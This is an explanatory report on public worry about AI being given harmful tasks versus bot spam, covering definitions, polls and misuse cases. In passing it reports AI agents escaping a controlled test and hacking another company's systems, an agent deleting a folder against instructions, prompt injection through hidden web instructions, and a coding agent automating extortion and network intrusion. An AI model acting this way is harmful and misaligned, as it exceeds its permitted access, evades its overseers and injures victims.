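# Public Worry About AI Being Given Harmful Tasks, Compared With Worry About Bot Spam

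## What the two worries are about

Public worry about automated systems takes at least two forms. Some people fear that someone will direct a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system to do serious harm, such as shutting down a power grid or helping make a biological weapon. Others are tired of the automated messages, fake accounts, scams and low-quality content that arrive every day. Often the same people have both concerns. The two problems involve much of the same technology and sometimes the same culprits. But they developed separately, and the terms for them have changed so much that two people can agree there is a "bot problem" while thinking of different things.

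### The vocabulary

A *bot* is a program that posts, sends messages or browses automatically. It may use a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it), or it may be a few lines of code on a timer. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, show that since the 1990s people have used the word for the crawlers that index web pages for search engines, for chatbots, for hijacked home computers that send junk mail, and for automated accounts on social media. They point out that crawlers and similar programs, which never talk to anyone, make up most of the bots counted in a figure that writers on social media manipulation often open with, the estimate that bots create more than half of all web traffic. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how many fake people are online. The usual term for a bot that poses as a person is *social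 bot*, which Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, define as a program that produces content and interacts with humans on social media while trying to pass for one of them.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as sending email or running code, to reach a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds in its glossary that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. A script that posts the same advertisement every hour is a bot but not an agent, while a system that picks its own targets, writes to each one and adapts to their replies is both a bot and an agent.

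The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs a bot or agent and sets its goal. Several parties can share that role. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, distinguishes between the principal, for whom the agent acts, the party that assigns the task, and the party that keeps the system running. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds the developer, whose safeguards limit what the agent will do for anyone. In the simplest criminal case, a scammer rents access to a model, writes the instructions and keeps the money, and so fills every role except the developer's.

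*Bot spam* means unwanted messages, posts or accounts that someone produces automatically and in bulk. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources for mail systems to block, uses a stricter definition for email, under which a message is spam only if it is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. This excludes a single job enquiry from a stranger and a newsletter that its recipients signed up for. Content does not matter, so an honest advertisement and a swindle are both spam if they go to a million people who never agreed to receive them.

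*AI slop* is low-quality AI-generated content that someone publishes in bulk, usually for clicks or income. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison had promoted the term a year and a half earlier by analogy with spam. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) drew slop and spam as overlapping circles. A hand-written advertisement sent to millions counts only as spam. His example of slop that wasn't spam was an AI-written travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, decline to define slop formally but list three typical features, which are surface competence with little substance, far less effort than the same work would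 take without AI, and mass production. They also defend some slop, arguing that people want more specialised content than humans can supply. Other scholars still disagree over whether slop is waste or a form of culture, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026).

A *scam* is a deception meant to take money or information. Bot spam carries many scams, but many others involve no automation. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) traces the best-known scam, the "Nigerian prince" email, back to the "Spanish Prisoner" letters of the late 1800s, which also asked for an upfront fee in exchange for a promised fortune.

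### Three routes to harm

An automated system can do harm because someone wanted it to, because the system or its operator handled a harmless task carelessly, or because the system acted against its operator.

This division is close to one that researchers at Google DeepMind use. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by asking who the adversary is. In *misuse* it is the user, who might have an AI system help attack critical infrastructure. In *misalignment* it is the AI system itself: it gives its human overseers convincing answers, say, although it has the information to tell that they are wrong. In a *mistake* there is no adversary. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. (They add a fourth area for harm that arises from many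 actors together, with no single one at fault.)

A *sinister task* is a seriously harmful goal that a person gives to an AI system. It is a form of misuse, which other researchers call malicious use. *Loss of control* is harm that nobody asked for, caused by an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase much more narrowly, for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Their definition excludes an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a folder, although its operator has lost control of it in the everyday sense.

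Carelessness gets less attention than the other two routes and probably deserves more, since it can cause harm without a malicious person or a rebellious AI. Often the careless one is a person who gives an experimental agent access to a bank account and an inbox, asks it to tidy things up, and leaves it unsupervised.

Real cases can mix the routes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of the system. A more ordinary puzzle is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page carries them out. To the operator this looks exactly like loss of control, but someone other than the operator did ask for the harm. The attacker's request counts as a sinister task if its hidden goal is grave enough.

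### One program, three instructions

Suppose a program writes and sends a suitable message to each address on a list, then answers the replies. Its operator first tells it to advertise shoes. Nobody on the list asked to hear about shoes, so this is bot spam. Each recipient loses a few seconds and is somewhat irritated.

The operator then tells the same program to send invoices for goods that nobody ordered. Most people delete them, but some pay. Each victim might lose a few hundred dollars, and the total could be large.

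Finally, the operator gives it a hospital's staff directory and tells it to pose as the hospital's technical department and ask staff to confirm their passwords, so that an accomplice can get in and disable the computers. This task is sinister because patients could die, yet the code is almost the same as in the shoe example. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) similarly observes that a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

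Purpose and severity get worse together in this sequence, but they are separate scales. Purpose is what the operator wanted, while severity is how much harm was done or could have been done. If a fault made the shoe program send its advertisement two million times to the address where a hospital receives urgent referrals, a referral could go unread and a patient could die, even though the operator only wanted to sell shoes. An operator could also send one false invoice, for five dollars, to one person who deletes it. That purpose is fraudulent, but the invoice does no harm.

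The false invoices, like scams in general, fall between the two worries. They resemble the attack on the hospital in purpose, since the operator means to hurt the recipient, but they resemble the shoes example in volume, channel and size of individual loss. Experts classify scams both ways. Bengio and colleagues put them under malicious use, in the same part of their risk list as biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely enough to include any practice intended to compromise the security of an individual. Spamhaus counts a scam as spam if it is sent in bulk, and Ferrara names fraud as one of the two main purposes of email spam, along with advertising.

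Some scams hardly resemble spam. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions after criminals deceived them with cloned voices or faked video. Such a scam requires careful preparation for a single target and no bulk mailing. Anyone comparing the two worries therefore has to decide which one includes scams, and that choice alone can determine which worry looks bigger.

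### Two histories

Ferrara dates the first digital spam to 1978, when the Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services on over six thousand Usenet newsgroups, which were public discussion boards. Ferrara calls this the first mass email campaign, although the ads were posts rather than emails. Users were outraged, the firm went out of business, and one partner was later disbarred. Others still copied the tactic because sending a message to a million people cost next to nothing. By the 2000s spammers were running networks of hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers, and Gorwa and Guilbeault report that the big ones could send billions of emails a day.

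In 2019, Ferrara described the large providers' mail filters as close to perfect, but by then spam had spread to instant messages, search results, product reviews and social media. Twitter, founded in 2006, let outside programmers automate accounts freely, and political operators took advantage of this. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite a small network of automated accounts that smeared a candidate in a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, and a larger campaign in Russia a year later that flooded activists' hashtags until nobody could follow the discussion. Ferrara's own research identified hundreds of thousands of bots in the political conversation on Twitter before the 2016 United States presidential election, and human users shared the bots' posts as readily as other humans' posts. Ferrara does not claim to know how this affected the vote, but the worry about spam, which had been about clutter,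 now extended to elections.

The fear of sinister tasks has a more literary past. The word "robot", from which "bot" comes, spread through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rise up and kill nearly all of humanity. By contrast, the robot in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) takes the face of a woman the workers trust and leads them to ruin on its inventor's orders. Bengio and colleagues note that the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility of losing control of intelligent machines. Obedient machines used by people with bad intentions attracted less study.

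Brundage and colleagues set out to correct that. Their February 2018 report came out of a workshop at the University of Oxford a year earlier and had 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups. It covered attacks on computers, on people and property, and on politics, using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It left out unintended harm, which the field of AI safety already studied. In one of the more dramatic scenarios, a cleaning robot slips in among those belonging to a ministry, sweeps the corridors for a while, then recognises the finance minister and explodes.

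People remember the report mainly for its drones, but one of its main arguments is about a technique spammers use, so the histories of the two worries already overlap there. *Phishing* is the use of messages from a falsely trustworthy sender to extract passwords or money. Attackers had always had to choose between generic phishing, which takes little effort but seldom works, and messages tailored to one victim, which take skilled labour but work much better. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University that Ferrara describes, a message that seemed to come from the university got the user's credentials 16% of the time when the sender was unknown and 72% of the time when it posed as a friend. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do the tailoring, which would let attackers send effective messages to many people.

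Making AI obedient is also an incomplete answer to the fear that machines will rebel. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want will also do what bad people want. They think methods that avoid this trade-off are possible in principle.

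### What language models changed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back the largest version for nine months. It said it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, which are mostly worries about bots. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the evidence that November in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). They found people online discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do either. It was still hard to get convincing messages from the model without a human checking them.

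That obstacle did not last. Six months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its next model, GPT-3, pointed out that spam, phishing and similar abuses had depended on people to write good enough text. It also reported that readers had difficulty telling several paragraphs of GPT-3's prose from a person's. Bengio and colleagues cite a later experiment with conversation, which is harder to fake. After five minutes of conversation, participants mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time.

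Even with convincing text, somebody still has to choose the targets, send the messages, read the answers and use the stolen password. Agents can take over those steps too. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes the excitement in early 2026 over OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers outside the big companies' rules, and Moltbook, a discussion forum open only to bots. It forecasts both worries: floods of slop and spam on every platform not yet swamped, and agents that attack computer systems for data and ransom. It also predicts that careless users will have agents that erase personal data or use up budgets. The invented message program was slightly artificial in 2018, but it now fits the ordinary description of an agent.

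### Three views

People who think about both worries tend towards one of three positions.

- **Sinister tasks first:** a single successful attack could do damage that no quantity of junk messages would equal, so prevention has to come before the evidence is complete.
- **Bot spam and scams first:** these already cost very many people money, time and trust, and attention should go to the harm that is happening.
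- **One problem:** the same tools, operators and weak defences lie behind both, so it makes little sense to rank them.

Part of the disagreement is about values, especially how much weight to give a small chance of disaster against a certainty of small losses. Much of it is about facts. For example, the case for treating the two worries as a single problem is much weaker if mass scammers and serious attackers share neither methods nor infrastructure. The amount of worry may or may not match the amount of harm, which is hard to judge when one problem consists of billions of messages and the other partly of events that have not occurred. Rising attention to one problem may also reduce attention to the other, an effect called *crowding out*. Deciding which worry should come first is urgent only if they compete in this way. Each worry has already led governments and companies to act, and a problem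 that already has laws, filters and budgets may gain less from further alarm than one that has few.

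## What surveys show about each worry

In September 2026 several American pollsters asked the public how AI might harm people. Two asked whether the danger lay more with AI systems acting alone or with the people who use them, and both found more worry about the people. Neither comparison included spam, so comparing worry about harmful tasks with worry about bot spam means using polls that asked rather different questions.

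### People using AI, and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, asked whether respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% said humans, 33% said AI agents, 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

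This question compares worry about sinister tasks with worry about loss of control, but the 52% who chose "humans using AI" probably include some people worried about bots. A respondent worried about phone scams that use cloned voices would pick that answer, and so would one worried about a government spying on its citizens. The loss-of-control answer covers only one kind of culprit, which puts it at a disadvantage.

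Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people". The figures show that more people chose that answer, but they don't measure how much more worried those people were. Someone who found the two dangers almost equal counts the same in the 52% as someone who never thinks about agents.

Quinnipiac also found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll's headline combines these figures as 73%. The question didn't specify whether anyone would be directing those systems, so the answers don't belong to either side of the first comparison.

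Respondents had just seen a month of alarming news about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, describes some of it. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing. In September, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic publicly resigned over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Major AI companies called for a slowdown, and 69% of the 1,277 adults in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of that call. Quinnipiac's release opens with a reference to the "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

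Most of this news coverage drew attention to loss of control. If headlines alone drove the answers, worry about autonomous agents should have ranked high in Quinnipiac's question, but it trailed worry about human misuse by 19 points. That makes the lead for human misuse more believable, although the news may have narrowed it.

Some answers also barely changed after the news. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a three-point difference between two samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

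CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted with the polling company YouGov between 16 and 18 September, found the same order as Quinnipiac by a different method. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Because both groups are majorities, at least some respondents, and probably a great many, hold both fears, which an either-or question can't show.

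In a poll published in October 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked Americans how likely foreign governments were to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely, and 43% thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). This measures expectation more than worry, and an attack is more likely over 20 years than over a shorter period. Respondents could also have taken "attack" to mean anything from a strike on a power station to a flood of fake accounts.

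An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, which ran from 9 to 13 October 2026, asked about more specific outcomes. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's text, gives the share of people who saw a high risk of each of five outcomes: AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%).

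The 73% doesn't necessarily reflect worry about AI being given harmful tasks, because the item was about "AI hacking" and didn't mention a hacker. One respondent may have pictured a criminal gang using a good model, while another may have pictured OpenAI's agents, which had broken into a company's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. None of the five outcomes was spam, scams or fake accounts, so this poll can't show how those would have ranked.

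In the ABC poll, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all saw a high risk of hacking, but 40% of Democrats and only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Other polls also find a partisan gap on AI risk in general and on the end of humanity. In an Economist/YouGov poll conducted between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

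Liberals have only recently become more worried than conservatives about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in 2023, and at 61% and 44% by September 2026. Meanwhile, President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", so people's answers about extinction may partly reflect their views of him. Hacking isn't tied to Trump in this way, and CBS, which asked about harm to people, found that views didn't closely follow partisanship.

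### Sixteen worries on one scale

A much smaller survey comes closest to a direct comparison. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools about reasoning, recruited 403 people in the United States through the online platform Positly. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the researchers searched the internet for worries about AI, reduced them to 16, and showed them to each participant one at a time in random order. Participants rated their concern about each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

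The items that bear on the two worries ended up as follows. (A *deepfake* is a realistic fake image, recording or video made with AI, and *superintelligence* here means AI that drastically surpasses humans in every area.)

| Rank of 16 | Concern | What its short definition mentions | Nearest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | Deepfakes, fabricated text, swarms of bots posing as humans | Both |
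| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Faked voices, personalised phishing, personalised marketing emails | Both |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Surveillance and suppression by regimes or other powerful bodies | Sinister tasks |
| 6 | Weaponised drones | Weapons that choose and kill targets without meaningful human oversight | Mostly sinister tasks |
| 13 | Superintelligence | An AI with the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully | Loss of control |
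| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Poor articles, art and videos in search results and on YouTube | Bot spam |

Which worry ranks higher depends on how misinformation and scams, the first two rows, are classified. If they count as bot problems, bots take the top two places. If they count as malicious use, as Bengio and colleagues classify scams, malicious use takes the top three and the only pure case of online clutter comes fourteenth. The definitions don't help to settle this. A participant may have given misinformation a 4 because of fake accounts, a forged video of a candidate, or the mention of harm to "public trust and democratic processes" at the end of the definition.

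The list also omits attacks on power grids, biological weapons and hacking, which are the sinister tasks that specialists discuss most, and it omits ordinary spam. It does show fairly well that clutter without deception for money or politics worries these people less than deception does.

The exact order of the worries is uncertain because most neighbours in the ranking have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. These are ranges calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of them would contain the true average. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. therefore treats only the broad pattern as reliable: the top three worries are clearly above everything from fifth place down, jobs in fourth place overlap with at least one of the top three, and concern about AI systems themselves suffering is far below the rest. Travis M. also notes that the averages in the middle of the list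 are close together. Superintelligence in thirteenth place and low-quality content in fourteenth are therefore best read as a tie, and the drones' lead over both may not mean much.

However, some neighbouring items could differ even though their intervals overlap, because requiring separate intervals is a rather strict test. Suppose the ratings for each item have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 1.2 points, which is plausible on a five-point scale. With 403 people, each interval then extends about 0.12 points either side of the average, so two intervals separate only when the averages are more than 0.23 points apart. But the same people rated every item, so each person's two answers can be compared directly. If ratings of the two items correlate at about 0.5, that comparison would detect a gap of roughly 0.12 points.

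Every pair of concerns correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Someone who worries a lot about slop probably also worries more than average about superintelligence, and the public doesn't seem to divide into one camp that fears bots and another that fears catastrophe. CBS similarly found that people who expect AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

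Part of that correlation may come from the questionnaire, because some people choose high numbers on any scale and all 16 questions had the same format. Even with a correlation of 0.48, individuals can differ considerably in how they rank the concerns.

The main weakness of the Clearer Thinking survey is its sample. The 403 respondents had signed up for online studies; 74% said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI, and only one claimed no knowledge. People like this may spend more time online than average and so meet more bots and AI content. The confidence intervals account for random sampling error among such people, but not for how they differ from people who don't sign up. The ABC poll, by contrast, used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. The Clearer Thinking survey also took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's resignations made the news, so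 superintelligence might rank higher now.

### Meeting bots and AI content

There are fewer polls about bots that people have encountered than about what AI might do one day. The usual baseline is a Pew Research Center survey of 4,581 American adults from the summer of 2018, four years before ChatGPT. About two-thirds had heard of social media bots. Of those, 80% thought the accounts mostly served bad purposes, and only 47% were at least somewhat confident they could recognise one. Even then, people associated bots with malice as much as with nuisance, perhaps because the 2016 election was less than two years earlier.

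Since then the worry has spread from fake accounts to anything people see on a screen. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. It found that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and it asked them to explain why in their own words. Of these, 18% mentioned, without prompting, damage to accurate information, such as the difficulty of telling what is real from what AI has made. One man in his thirties wrote that misinformation was already a huge problem and that AI could produce it much faster than people can.

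YouGov got a similar result from open-ended interviews about AI. The second most common topic was "information integrity and bias", which people discussed rather negatively (sentiment 3.5 out of 10) but with a lot of interest (engagement 7.4 out of 10). The category includes fake images, but also biased answers and chatbot errors such as wrong dates, and those last two have little to do with bot spam.

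All these surveys record people's impressions. People can't report a bot they mistook for a person, and participants in the GPT-4o experiment made that mistake more often than not. As bots get better at imitating humans, people could notice fewer of them while meeting more. Surveys of scam victims are a better guide to financial losses, because victims tend to notice those losses, and they belong with the case for putting bot spam and scams first.

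### Beyond the United States

Almost all of these figures are American. The best recent international comparison is a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026 with more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, 55% to 65% of respondents said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or that the risk was significant or moderate, while 22% to 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll.

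Answers differed less among the six countries than their politics might suggest. Across all six, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the United States, 17% thought so, another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings from the industry.

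The Public First question was about the end of the world, so it can't show whether Germans or Spaniards mind bots more than Americans do. Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans with an interest in AI and found deception at the top of their worries and slop near the bottom. That order may be particular to this group, or it may also hold in other countries.

### How the question changes the answer

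Between late May and mid-October 2026, four polls asked Americans about human extinction or something close to it. The lowest figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of them thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac's figure was 73%.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
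|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned | 38% |
| Public First, via Blaze Media | Destruction almost certain, or a significant or moderate risk | 63% |
| Public First, via Blaze Media | Destruction almost certain, or a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
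| The Argument, via Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

Most of the difference disappears when the mild answers in the middle are excluded, so headline figures of three-quarters and a quarter of Americans can reflect much the same public opinion. The share answering "very concerned" or at least "a significant risk" is between 27% and 38% in all four polls.

The format of a question can reverse which of two dangers ranks higher. In an invented example, 100 people rate two dangers from 0 to 4. Sixty of them give an AI attack on a hospital a 4 and bot spam a 3. The other forty give spam a 4 and the attack a 1, because they don't believe it will happen. If the survey asks everyone to choose, as Quinnipiac did, the attack ranks first by 60 to 40. If it averages the ratings, as Clearer Thinking did, spam ranks first by 3.4 to 2.8. Both results are correct, but a forced choice ignores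 how strongly people feel, while an average lets a minority with a strong preference outweigh a majority with a slight one.

When asked an open question, people can only mention what comes to mind. Among the 57% in Pew's survey who rated the risks of AI as high, the most common explanation was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), which neither of Quinnipiac's two options covers. Damage to accurate information followed at 18%, then people's ability to control AI at 17%. The use of AI for nefarious purposes, including crime, was mentioned by 11% of this group, or about 6% of all adults. Control therefore ranked above misuse, the opposite of Quinnipiac's order.

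The surveys probably contradict each other less than they seem to. Pew sorted answers by content, and its example for the control category is a man who expected society to be too slow to regulate AI and didn't mention rogue agents. Its example of nefarious use is a man who worried about criminals faking people's faces and voices, which another coder might have put under accurate information. The surveys are also 15 months apart. Even so, the gap between 11% and 52% suggests that many people fear misuse once somebody mentions it, but that it isn't the first worry that comes to mind.

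Opinion researchers use the term *salience* for how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a person's choices, as distinct from how worried the person claims to be when asked. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, although 27% thought it likely to end humanity. Of all voters, 25% held that belief and left AI off their list. The headline's "don't care" overstates this a little, since a voter with two choices has to leave out nearly everything. But Blue Rose Research (2026) also ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance, even though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

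Answers also depend on whether a question asks about society or about the respondent. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Similarly, 43% of Clearer Thinking's participants were more concerned for society than for themselves, while only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Because a power grid failure affects a whole region and spam reaches individual inboxes, a survey that asks only about society may draw more worry about the grid relative to spam, though none of these surveys tested that.

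Some questionnaires also rank the dangers before respondents answer. In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) described some worries to respondents as "long term or hypothetical", such as bad actors using AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons, and AI programs that humans could no longer control. It said it would return to these later and began with "immediate concerns" about programs already in use. This is a reasonable way to organise a long questionnaire, but it also suggests to respondents that the long-term worries are less urgent.

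Clearer Thinking tested whether describing each concern in more detail changed people's answers. It gave 200 participants only a one-sentence definition of each concern and gave 203 others the same definition plus a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Because both groups saw the same definitions, the experiment couldn't show what would happen if bot swarms moved from the misinformation item to the one on low-quality content, or if a worry were labeled "hypothetical".

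None of these pollsters asked people to choose between "sinister tasks" and "bot spam", and both phrases would work poorly in a survey. Most respondents would not know the first phrase, and the word "sinister" would push them towards an answer. "Bot" could mean a fake person or a search engine's crawler, and "spam" sounds trivial even when the message is a fraud that could take someone's savings. Pollsters also tend to ask about the AI topics in the news, which in 2026 were agents, jobs and extinction.

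Survey questions would work better if they described the two dangers plainly, such as someone using AI to shut down a hospital, compared with the automated messages and fake accounts that people come across online. Even then, "concern" would cover how bad a danger would be, how likely it is and how often it happens, and the two dangers differ on all three. A fairer survey would ask about severity, likelihood and frequency separately. It would also ask about scams separately so that they couldn't skew the comparison in either direction.

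## The case for putting sinister tasks first

People who put sinister tasks first care more about how bad a danger could be than how often it strikes. A million junk messages waste a little time and are soon forgotten, but an attack with a contagious disease could kill a million people, which no later change of policy could undo. They also argue that AI lets more people attempt such attacks, that defences take a long time to build, and that ordinary people can't escape the risk by being careful.

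Dario Amodei gives the fullest recent version of this argument in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has unusually good evidence of misuse and a commercial interest in how people see that misuse.

### The worst case

Of the ways a person could use AI to cause destruction, Amodei fears biological weapons most. Some pathogens could kill millions if someone released them to spread as widely as possible. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly, so much of the damage would come before any response.

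Amodei worries even more about people who use AI to seize or keep power. A dictator today depends on officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that limit, and a government that had them could be extremely hard to overthrow. This harm is irreversible in a different way from a plague's. The likely culprits are well-resourced states and large organisations.

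Amodei ranks hacking lower because it is much less likely to kill people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up. This is a problem for the whole argument, because its worst cases are biological and political, while most of the public evidence that people already give AI seriously harmful tasks is about hacking.

### More people who could try

Killing on a large scale takes motive and ability, and Amodei argues that few people have had both. Someone able to create and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. The rare exceptions include the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 but didn't manage to make a contagious weapon. An AI system that guided its user through every step could give an angry person with no training the ability to kill on a large scale.

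AI could make biological attacks more frequent even if nobody becomes more malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people could carry out such an attack and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in any given year. That makes one attempt every thousand years on average. If AI raises the number of capable people to ten million and their motives stay the same, the average rises to one attempt a year. Not every attempt would work, so the number of successful attacks also depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed.

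It is hard to tell how much AI has raised the first of those numbers. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, but answering questions is easier than growing a virus. An *uplift study* is a better measure because it compares people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, usually on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The early studies found little or no benefit, though their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. A later study found that AI without safeguards helped substantially.

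Amodei estimates that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How alarming this is depends on the starting point, since tripling a chance of one in a million gives three in a million. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's misuse report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the company's 2025 models as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

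The evidence about hacking is better. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

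Some of that rise may come from better detection, as the three researchers acknowledge, and they included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail. They also found that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so the people who got the most dangerous help were not, on the whole, much more expert than the others. However, most users were still using AI for preparation. Claude helped 69% of them develop attack tools, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

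AI also saves skilled attackers labour. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Bengio and colleagues, the attackers automated 80–90% of the effort. Guru and colleagues add that the humans chose the overall direction and ordered the final download of stolen files, while Claude explored the networks, collected credentials and decided what to probe next. The attackers used no wider a range of techniques than dozens of medium-risk users did. They stood out for building software around the model that let it carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

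### What people have already asked for

The first of three well-documented cases is a large extortion operation against organisations with sensitive data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes how a criminal ran it with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent automated nearly every stage, from finding weak points to entering the networks. It also chose which data to copy, read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and produced alarming ransom notes to display on their screens, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* reports that the operation hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal wanted money,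 as a common fraudster does, but interfering with an emergency service can kill people.

In the second case, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, news media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Claude helped the activist develop a way to break into websites through an undocumented flaw, and the method worked on at least four sites. The activist also had AI agents copy about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The operation ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so other people paid for the computing.

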